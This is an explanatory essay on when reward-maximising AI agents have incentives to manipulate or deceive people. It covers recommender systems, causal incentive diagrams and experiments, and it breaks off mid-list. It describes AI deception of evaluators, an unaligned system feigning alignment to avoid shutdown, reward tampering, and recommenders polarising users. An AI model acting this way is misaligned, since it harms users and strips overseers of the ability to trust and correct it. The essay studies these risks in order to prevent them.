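# When reward-maximising agents have an incentive to manipulate or deceive

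## The argument and the terms it uses

A reward-maximising agent is a computer system that chooses its actions to get as much as it can of a numerical score called reward. Its designers attach the reward to results they want, such as a won game, a click on a video or a favourable rating. Often the reward reaches the agent through people, or through sensors and programs that stand in for people, and the agent's actions can affect them. The agent may then get the same rating for a persuasive falsehood as for good work. Since the late 2000s, researchers in AI safety, the field that aims to prevent harm from AI systems, have studied when such an agent has an incentive to manipulate or deceive the people around it. The problem is relevant to recommender systems, chatbots and programs that bargain with one another.

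Discussions of the subject often conflate three questions: whether deception would raise a given agent's reward, whether training would lead the agent to discover this, and whether the agent then deceives anyone. A system may never learn to deceive even if deception would greatly increase its reward.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning an agent learns from reward instead of from worked examples. At each step it observes something of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it turns observations into actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The return is the total reward over an episode, meaning one complete run of the task. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies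 between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts for about 3.5 now. Chance affects most tasks, so an agent can aim only to maximise its expected return, the return it would collect on average. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives the textbook formula, in which the system receives a reward function and a discount factor and learns the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

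The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count when the agent chooses an action or when training reinforces one. A long horizon gives the agent more opportunity to manipulate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) observes that a recommender system cannot addict a user in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could gradually change the user.

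Nobody can write a reward function by hand for a task like "give a helpful answer". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of outputs instead. Developers train a program, called the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the main system to score well with the reward model. The people and the reward model are both part of the reward channel, which is everything that comes between the agent's action and the resulting numerical reward and that the action could affect. Sensors, log files and grading scripts can also be part of it.

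### Four premises

The argument that an agent of this kind will manipulate or deceive needs four premises:

1. The agent's choices track expected return.
2. Its reward depends on something it can influence, such as a person's opinion, a sensor reading or a stored record.
3. Some manipulative route has a higher net return than every honest route.
4. The agent can find that route.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows almost directly. Here, an agent has an incentive for a behaviour to the extent that the behaviour raises its return, whether or not it ever learns the behaviour. A stricter notion, the instrumental control incentive, requires the gain to come through the thing the agent affects, such as the user's opinion. The incentive to manipulate therefore exists as soon as the agent can influence the reward channel and manipulation yields the highest return. How the agent responds to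 that incentive depends on its skill and on what governs its choices.

Each premise can fail, with different consequences. An agent that cannot affect the source of its reward has no incentive to manipulate or deceive. For example, a program that learns to leave a simulated maze under a fixed scoring rule it cannot alter has nobody to mislead. Designers can aim for something similar when the agent learns its reward function from people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls such a learning process "uninfluenceable" when the reward function depends only on the environment and lies outside the agent's control. This property is fragile, since a small change to the environment can open a learning process to manipulation. It is also hard to secure in a useful product, whose rewards will usually depend on what people do. Even when a system can influence people, Carroll and colleagues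 point out that it will probably have no incentive to change them if it has little power over them, because it would lose more reward by trying than it would gain.

An agent that can sway its judges may still get more reward by working honestly. If a grader checks every answer against a known solution, a wrong answer gets no reward however confident or eloquent it is, even though a person still assigns the reward.

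An agent sometimes fails to discover manipulation that would increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues list limited data, insufficient training and low capacity among the reasons, along with convergence to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would score higher. For example, an agent that has learned to do honest work fairly well may never try a lie that would bring more reward. The incentive to manipulate remains, so a more capable agent, or one trained for longer, may learn to do it.

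Finally, an agent may choose its actions on some basis other than expected return. Developers can train a system purely to imitate careful people. They can also compute the return inside a deliberately inaccurate model of the world, in which the agent's outputs have no effect on parts of the user's state. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hiding an incentive rather than removing it, because lying would still increase the return in reality, but the calculation that selects the agent's actions omits that increase. Whether ordinary trained networks maximise return at all is also disputed.

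The four premises do not account for every case of machine manipulation. Language models learn from novels, adverts and arguments in which people manipulate each other, and a model can reproduce this behaviour even when no reward depends on it. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice.

### An invented example

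A made-up example shows how payoffs determine whether an agent has an incentive to deceive. Suppose an agent writes research summaries for an evaluator and gets a reward of 10 for each approval. Honest work wins approval 60% of the time, but the effort, such as computing time, subtracts 2, so the agent nets 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 on average. A deceptive summary, which hides the papers the agent never read, wins approval 90% of the time and subtracts only 1 for effort, so it nets 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 before any penalty. The agent loses 10 when the evaluator catches a deception. If that happens one time in five, the expected penalty is 2 and deception nets 6, which is 2 more than honest work.

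Write q for the chance of detection. Deception nets 8 − 10q, which equals the honest 4 when q is 40%. In general the break-even chance is

q* = [(p_d − p_h) × R + (c_h − c_d)] / F

where R is the reward for approval, F the penalty, p_d and p_h the success rates of deception and honest work, and c_d and c_h their costs. The formula shows several ways to remove the incentive, and better detection is only one of them.

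| Situation | Honest work nets | Deception nets |
|---|---|---|
| Base case, 20% chance of detection | 4 | 6 |
| Detection rises to 40% | 4 | 4 |
| Detection rises to 50% | 4 | 3 |
| Detection stays at 20%, honest success rises to 80% | 6 | 6 |
| Detection stays at 20%, penalty rises to 20 | 4 | 4 |

Raising the success rate of honest work to 80% makes it as rewarding as deception at the original level of detection. If the task is so hard that honest work succeeds only 20% of the time, honest work yields no net reward, and deception yields more until the evaluator catches four attempts in five. An agent therefore has the most to gain from deception on the tasks it does worst.

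The argument is that an agent will deceive when deception brings the highest net return. People often call this the "cheapest" route to reward, but effort is only one part of the calculation. Suppose the deceptive summary takes 2.5 units of effort instead of 1, which is more than honest work takes. At 20% detection, its net return is 4.5, still higher than that of honest work.

The timing of the penalty also matters. Suppose the approval arrives at once, the penalty arrives ten steps later, and the agent discounts at 0.9 per step. The penalty of 10 is then equivalent to an immediate penalty of about 3.5, so deception yields 4.5 even if detection is certain, compared with 4 for honest work. More auditing would not change this unless the audit came sooner or the penalty grew.

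The agent would tell the truth if doing so earned more reward. It has no wish to harm the evaluator and no preference for falsehood, and the evaluator's false belief enters the calculation only through the 90% success rate.

### Influence, manipulation and deception

Influence is any change, good or bad, an agent causes in a person's beliefs, preferences or feelings. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting the person's judgement in ways the person would not endorse. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief because that belief serves the deceiver's objective.

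The broad term is needed because much influence is harmless or is what the product is for. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, which has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless if it did not do so. Manipulation also does not require falsehood. In another of their examples, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation because manipulation need not create a false belief.

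People disagree about what counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions by four ingredients: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They think covertness is probably required, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. It is less clear that harm is required. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by relying on people's inertia. One could call this beneficial manipulation, say that it wrongs people by bypassing their deliberation, or deny that it is manipulation.

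Philosophers disagree most sharply about whether manipulation requires intent. Daniel Susser and colleagues include intention in their definition. Marcia Baron requires less. In her view, a manipulator must intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about the means, but need not be aware of any intention to manipulate. For machines, part of the difficulty is measuring intent. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that they are making no claim about its mind or moral status. Applying such a test usually requires knowing what the system predicts and what it values, and both are hard to determine in language models.

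Defining manipulation without intent brings a different problem. During training, an agent often tries actions at random to see what they earn. If one of these actions happened to be covert, harmful and well rewarded, the definition would class it as manipulation even if the agent never repeated it. Carroll and colleagues find that too lax, because the system seems to have done it by accident.

A functional definition of deception classifies a signal by what it does, regardless of what the sender had in mind. Biologists use this kind of definition for animals. A harmless fly with a wasp's stripes, for example, deceives birds without planning anything. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adapts the idea to machines. It defines a signal as deceptive when the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby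 brings the sender an actual or potential benefit. It separates deception from error by asking whether the signal becomes more likely as its payoff rises, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what receivers believe and do. The random trial would fail the recurrence test, which answers much of the worry about accidents. The definition still depends partly on mental states, because comparing the receiver's belief with the sender's requires saying what a language model believes.

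Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, avoid even that. They define deception by comparing what a person does with what the same person would have done with the truth in view. Their running example is a shutdown game. An AI system is equally likely to be aligned with its human overseer's preferences (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1), and only the system knows which. It chooses to help (1) or not (−1). The overseer sees the choice, then leaves the system running (1) or shuts it down (−1). The payoffs are:

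system's payoff = V × (its own choice) + 10 × (overseer's choice)

overseer's payoff = V × (overseer's choice)

An unaligned system that acts in character refuses to help and gains 1, but the overseer shuts it down and it loses 10, for a total of −9. If it helps instead, it loses 1 for acting out of character and gains 10 for staying on, for a total of 9. So it helps, as an aligned system would. The overseer can then no longer tell from the help whether a system is aligned. It can do no better than leave both kinds running, and its average payoff falls from 1 to 0. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

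Ward and colleagues define an incentive to deceive in three steps. The system has an incentive to influence the overseer's decision if, roughly, the overseer would have decided differently had the system played a suboptimal policy. It has an incentive to signal V if that influence would disappear once the overseer could observe V directly. It has an incentive to deceive about V if, in addition, the overseer's actual decision differs from the one an informed overseer would make. All three conditions hold in the shutdown game, where an informed overseer would switch off every unaligned system but the actual overseer switches off none. The definition does not refer to beliefs or intentions. One practical consequence is that a system cannot have an incentive to deceive an overseer about something the overseer already observes.

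The drawback of this definition is its breadth. It covers lies of omission, cases where an AI denies a person information that the AI itself lacks, and cases where a person is misled as a side effect of the system's pursuit of accurate predictions. A definition that requires the false belief to serve the deceiver's objective would seem to exclude the side-effect cases. It still would not require intent, since a false belief can serve an objective because the agent planned it or because training reinforced whatever produced it, as natural selection did for the fly. Whether the incentive exists depends only on payoffs, so the dispute over intent does not affect it. The dispute matters more for deciding what to call a behaviour and for telling a reliable pattern from a fluke.

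### Where the argument comes from

Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008). He argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, among other things, "unless explicitly counteracted". He based his claim that such systems would be maximisers on a theorem from economics. According to the theorem, an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, where utility is a numerical measure of how much it values outcomes. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving between the three cities, spending money on petrol only to end up where they started. Omohundro thought that a system able to examine and rewrite itself would remove such faults.

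In a 2008 conference talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro applied the idea to a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can raise the number without playing chess. If its goal is to win actual games, changing the number doesn't help. Omohundro compared the first robot to laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and refused food, the source of the term "wireheading". He also wrote that almost all systems would protect their utility measurements from corruption. By this kind of reasoning, an agent would either tamper with its measurements or guard against tampering, depending on exactly what it maximises.

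The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave a more general framework in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals unaltered. Misleading an overseer who might switch the agent off or retrain it would serve both of these intermediate goals. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people file tax returns for instrumental reasons, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

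In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the letter of its goal in a way its makers didn't want. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* summarises his example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile, and which manipulates their facial muscles instead of making them happy. It also answers the objection that such a clever machine would know what its makers meant, by saying that the machine would know but its goal would still be to produce smiles. Wireheading is a similar problem, in which the machine pursues the reward signal rather than smiles.

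Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) moved the argument from imagined machines to existing ones. Russell claimed that an algorithm built to maximise clicks does best if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", and that social media algorithms were already learning to do so. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he repeats that such algorithms "will" learn to manipulate people. A reader quoted the passage in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, and accepted the reasoning but doubted that this was happening. The reader argued that changing people is hard, and that for the algorithms of the day any gain from it would probably be lost in noise and in the larger gain from showing people what they already like. In terms of the four premises, the objection is that manipulation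 does not yet earn the most reward, or that the algorithm cannot find it.

Russell's remedy is to give up the fixed objective and build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. This does not solve the problem completely. Russell (2022) concedes in *If We Succeed* that human preferences change with experience, and that a machine trying to satisfy them might gradually shape them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

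### The strong claim and the conditional claim

The strong form of the argument, that any reward maximiser will manipulate, is false. The maze program has nobody to manipulate. The agent in the invented example maximises reward whether the evaluator catches a fifth or half of all deceptions, but it works honestly when the evaluator catches half.

Most sources that seem to make the strong claim attach a condition to it. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects smarter-than-human systems to have incentives to manipulate and deceive their operators "by default", and calls for designs that avert those incentives. Chen and colleagues write that AI systems "inevitably" deceive, but only if they have sufficient capability and incentive and external conditions trigger the behaviour. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, argues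 that his general claim needs more assumptions than he states, and considers humans as a counterexample. If an AI could have any motivation a human has, humans should show the drives he predicts in AI, and they mostly do not. Humans are poor maximisers of expected utility, so the example bears mainly on the premise that choices track return.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward. They approach this by asking when tampering becomes an instrumental goal for an agent and which designs prevent it. The claim that a reward maximiser will manipulate or deceive when the four premises hold is conditional in the same way. Stated like this, it is close to true by definition, so all the uncertainty is in the premises, which one can examine for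 a particular system and source of reward.

A more capable agent will search better and may well have more power over people, which would make those premises more likely to hold. The effect of capability on the payoffs is harder to predict, because an agent that lies more skilfully may also work more skilfully. Suppose an improved version of the invented summary writer succeeds honestly 80% of the time, up from 60%, while the evaluator's chance of catching its deceptions drops from 20% to 10%. Honest work now nets 6 and deception 7, so the incentive to deceive remains, but is half as large as before. If honest success had instead risen to 95%, honest work would net 7.5, and the improved agent would have no reason to deceive.

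## A recommender paid by the click

A content recommender is a program that chooses which posts, videos or articles a person sees. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for every click. Whether the user clicks depends partly on the user's opinions, which the posts can change, so the recommender may be able to get more reward by changing those opinions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such a recommender to show how designers can check for an incentive to manipulate before they train anything. The designers in the example want posts that suit each user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict.

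### The causal influence diagram

The method starts with a causal influence diagram, in which each node stands for a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, a utility node for the quantity the agent maximises, and structure nodes for all other variables. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before choosing.

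For the recommender, the posts are the decision, the user's opinion after reading them is a structure node, and the clicks are the utility. The posts affect the clicks by two routes:

posts → clicks

posts → opinion → clicks

The direct route exists because some posts suit the user better than others. The designers want the system to use this route, but they worry about the route through the user's opinions. A fuller diagram adds the user's original opinions and the system's model of them, which the system uses to choose posts.

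The system can fill a feed with political posts, which leave the user polarised, or apolitical posts, which leave the user moderate. The diagram contains no numbers, so the table uses invented figures for the clicks per 100 posts.

| Posts | Moderate user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 30 | 20 |
| Political | 25 | 45 |

An apolitical feed gets 30 clicks and a political feed gets 45. Moderate users like political posts less than apolitical ones, so the political feed gets more clicks only because it polarises its reader, who would otherwise stay moderate. A system that maximises clicks therefore shows political posts.

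### Defining the incentive

To measure how much the recommender gains by changing a user's opinion, we have to let the opinion change while the posts stay the same. This requires a nested counterfactual, which is one what-if question inside another. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer who can put a lecture online, which affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. The nested question is how the students would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were the same as if it had been put online.

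In the table, political posts would get 25 clicks from a user whose opinion was what it would have been after apolitical posts, compared with the 45 they actually get. U is the number of clicks, O is the user's opinion, and d is the alternative decision, which here is to show apolitical posts. O_d is the opinion the user would have after d. The nested counterfactual U_{O_d} is the number of clicks political posts would get if the user's opinion were O_d.

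Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X by comparing the two quantities. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

where E is the average over chance events, given what the agent observed, and d is some decision the agent could have made. Here 25 differs from 45, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

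The definition requires a difference in clicks, but the recommender need not gain clicks by changing the user's opinion. Suppose polarised users gave political posts only 28 clicks instead of 45. The apolitical feed would then be best, at 30. But a polarised user would give apolitical posts only 20 clicks, so the recommender would still have an incentive to influence the user's opinion, in this case by keeping the user moderate.

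### Reading the incentive off the arrows

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if at least one set of numbers that fits its arrows produces the incentive. This requires a chain of arrows from the decision through X to the utility.

To prove this, suppose there is no such chain, so at least one of its two parts is missing. If no path of arrows leads from the decision to X, a different decision would have left X unchanged, whatever chance events occurred. Giving X the value it would have had under that decision therefore leaves the utility the same. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X cannot affect the utility. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive. Everitt and colleagues also prove that, for any diagram with the chain, one can choose numbers that produce the incentive, so no test that uses only the arrows can be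 sharper.

Under an older concept, a variable has value of control if the agent would do better by being able to set it at will. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues used this concept in their first attempt to infer incentives from a diagram, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). Carey and colleagues point out that it overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no means of doing so. The instrumental control incentive adds the requirement that the agent's decision can affect the variable. Half of the variables in the recommender's fuller diagram meet one criterion but not the other.

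| Variable | Can have value of control | Can have an instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|
| User's original opinions | Yes | No |
| System's model of those opinions | Yes | No |
| User's opinions after reading | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Yes | Yes |

The system might earn more if its users had been polarised from the start, but no post can change what someone thought before reading it.

The graphical test has limits, and Everitt and colleagues state most of them. A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but not that it exists or how strong it is. If moderate and polarised users clicked equally often on every kind of post, the incentive would be zero, but the diagram could still have the same arrows. The diagram also looks the same whether polarising a user brings in 20 extra clicks or one.

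The test can also miss an incentive if the diagram lacks an arrow. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) give an example in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A diagram that contains only recorded clicks omits the users' hidden interests, and with them the path by which a recommender could increase its reward by changing those interests. Designers often know much of the causal structure because they built the system, but building it doesn't show them what its users' hidden interests are.

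### Paying for predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose a change to the reward. Engineers first train a separate model of the user's original tastes, then reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, whatever the user actually does. Posts still affect the user's opinion, but no arrow now leads from that opinion to the reward, so the recommender has no incentive to change it. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that suit the user's original tastes. With the invented numbers, the model predicts 30 clicks for apolitical posts and 25 for political ones, so the recommender shows apolitical posts.

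This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. Suppose the engineers train it on records of people who had already spent weeks reading political posts. Those people clicked on 45 of every 100 political posts, so the model learns that rate and the recommender fills the feed with politics again. The graphical test does not detect this, because the graph still has no path from today's posts through opinion to the reward. The system polarises its users as before, though it no longer has a formal incentive to. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own, so that the data excludes the effect of earlier posts.

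A frozen model also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed. A system that relies on the old model would keep showing this person very little politics. To update the model safely, designers would have to separate changes that the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway, and Kasirzadeh and Evans regard that as an unsolved problem.

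### Path-specific objectives

The frozen model is one case of a more general method. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into a robust part, which the agent may use to earn reward, and a delicate part, which it should not use as a means to an end. A variable is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage deliberately. Users' political beliefs are an example. It may be wrong for a company to rank them from better to worse, so it cannot simply reward the better ones.

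Their agent maximises only the part of its effect on return that does not pass through the delicate variable. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a default action, and work out how the delicate variable would develop if the agent took it.
2. For each action the agent might take, let everything else respond to that action, but hold the delicate variable to its course under the default.
3. Take the action with the highest return in this partly hypothetical world.

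This reverses the nested counterfactual in the definition of the incentive, because everything except the opinion now responds to the alternative decision, instead of only the opinion.

In the invented example, the system's choice depends on the default feed. If the default is apolitical, the system treats the user as moderate throughout, expects 30 clicks from apolitical posts and 25 from political ones, and chooses apolitical posts. If the default is political, it treats the user as polarised, expects 20 clicks from apolitical posts and 45 from political ones, and chooses political posts. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to set the default by simulating what would happen under a policy the designers trust. Where that is impossible, designers can use a rule for how the delicate variable tends to change by itself, or hold it at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues class the frozen preference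 model as holding the variable fixed.

A toy problem shows the resulting behaviour. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary reward maximiser pushes the person and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it expects no reward from that route and takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. It therefore responds to changes in the delicate variable without having a reason to cause them. In a problem this simple, a designer could get the same result with a penalty of 11 for pushing, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can specify the right penalty.

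An agent with no incentive to manipulate users can still change their opinions as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate variable stable if actions that are not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and their method makes an agent safe only when the variable is stable. Opinions may not be stable, because the posts that best fit a user's current views could also happen to radicalise that user. In their test with simulated users who grew fonder of whatever topic they saw, the method slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

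In practice, experiments generally cannot measure a path-specific effect beyond a single step, because the same person's opinions would have to develop under one feed while the person read another. A simulation can measure it, but only if it models people well. Designers also have to observe the delicate variable at least partly, which is hard with beliefs, and decide, as a moral matter, what counts as delicate.

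### Two simulated recommenders

Even if a recommender could get more clicks by changing users' opinions, training might not teach it to do so. Two groups have examined this question with simulated users. Kasirzadeh and Evans define the incentive and the learned behaviour separately. They call "user tampering" learnable if the recommender can raise its expected reward by changing the user's interests. The recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations didn't affect preferences.

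Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. It discounts later clicks only slightly, by a factor of 0.999 per step. There are five kinds of user. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on later left-wing posts rises on average, up to a maximum of 75%. Left-wing posts raise right-wing users' chance of clicking on later right-wing posts in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised, but they simplified it heavily.

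A rough calculation shows why the effect can increase total clicks. Showing the strong left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. If seven such posts were enough to reach the ceiling, the total loss would be 2.1 clicks. Each later left-wing post would then get 0.35 more expected clicks than before, or 5.25 more over the last 15 recommendations.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the system with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Over 10,000 test runs per user, the system consistently spent roughly the first quarter of a run identifying which side left-wing users were on. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, though few clicked on them, and in the second half it showed mostly left-wing ones. For right-wing users it did the reverse. The simulation gave it no way to polarise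 centrists, and it showed them posts close to their initial tastes. The same pattern appeared with users whose preferences had not appeared in training.

Tampering seems to have added little reward. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the run and then stuck with whichever source had done best, received a similar total. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on the tampering policy even though less harmful ones received about as much reward. The comparison is imperfect, however, because random recommendations also polarise some users by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose a form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy, a guarantee that commercial systems built on large neural networks lack. The experiment therefore shows that the most rewarding policy in this small simulation is manipulative, but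 it gives less evidence about what a real recommender would learn.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how far a recommender shifts its users' preferences and what is lost by preventing this. They represented a user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Most users started near 130 degrees, but choices were least random around 80 and 270 degrees, which made users there easier to satisfy. Over ten steps, users tended to adopt preferences that suited the content they expected to see. One recommender was trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over all ten steps, and another considered only the current step.

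They then scored the chosen content against three sets of preferences: the ones users had when they saw it, the ones they started with, and the "natural" ones they would have developed under random recommendations. They trained penalised versions of both recommenders on all three scores, weighted equally.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
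| Current step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Current step only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, with content that its users would have found worthless at the outset. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised versions were trained on the scores in the last two columns, so their good results there are expected. A more useful result is that the penalty still worked when Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender on a model of users learned from 7,500 past interaction histories. Tested on the simulated users, that version scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43.

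Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the set-up so that a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. In both simulations, the researchers wrote the rule for how content changes people. The experiments show that ordinary training can find and use a way to manipulate users when one exists, but they can't show whether real users can be manipulated this way or whether doing so would increase the system's reward.

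### Evidence from real feeds

That requires looking at real platforms. In the path through opinion, posts can change a user's opinions, and the changed opinions can then affect what the user clicks. The evidence for the first effect is much better than for the second.

Rankings built on engagement change what people see and how they feel while reading. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected tweets from the feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person with the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely responses vary), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. After reading them, people felt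 worse about that side. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall but the political ones lower, so the ranking was not simply giving them the political content they said they wanted. The study looked at one point in time, and Milli and colleagues note that the effects on readers may not last.

A longer experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), found changes in what people believe. The researchers assigned 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. For users who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on party loyalty or affective polarisation, which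 is dislike of the other party compared with one's own.

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political views. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users who later left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found there. This may also be why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. People who prefer a chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

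The first arrow appears to be real, at least on X. The second requires that the changed user be worth more to the platform. Gauthier and colleagues found that engagement and conservative views rose together, but not that the new views caused the extra engagement. The algorithm also showed posts with almost five times as many likes on average, which could explain the extra engagement. They add that the political effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and those preferences could tilt a feed whether or not the tilt earns clicks.

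The best evidence on the second arrow comes from an attempt to reduce polarisation. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of volunteers on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The 9,386 participants saw either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, such as moving up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or adding news from credible sources. Taken together, the alternatives lowered affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

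Users spent more time on X with feeds that reduced their hostility to the other party. This counts against the simplest account, in which hostility keeps people on a platform and a polarised user is therefore always more profitable. The result does not isolate the effect of polarisation on time spent, because the alternative rankings also changed which posts users saw. The change in polarisation was also very small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers.

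None of these studies shows a system that steers preferences because doing so increases its reward. A ranking can polarise its audience without this kind of steering. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a simple mechanism by which personalised rankings that reward engagement increase polarisation and the reading of extreme content, and supports it with a controlled experiment. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked a tweet by predicting ten kinds of response to it, such as a reply, a retweet or a pause of at least two minutes. Such a score doesn't account for how the tweet might change the user's later behaviour.

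The way a platform chooses its ranking algorithm could still favour one that changes users. Milli and colleagues note that platforms compare algorithms in trials and look for those that keep users coming back. If one algorithm did better in a trial because it had made its users easier to engage, the company might adopt it without knowing the reason. To detect this, a researcher could use the test proposed by Kasirzadeh and Evans, which compares the deployed ranking with the one the same process would have produced if posts had no effect on users' preferences. Experiments that switch a feed on or off, or replace it with a kinder one, do not make that comparison.

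## A user whose preferences the system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that rewarding a recommender for people's real satisfaction, instead of a crude measure such as clicks, would not be enough to stop it from manipulating them. Even a system that measured satisfaction perfectly might get more reward by changing what satisfies a person.

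Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. An ordinary process of this kind has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a variable θ for the person's way of evaluating things, which can include preferences, beliefs and moods. It has five parts:

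- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the ways in which the person could come to evaluate things
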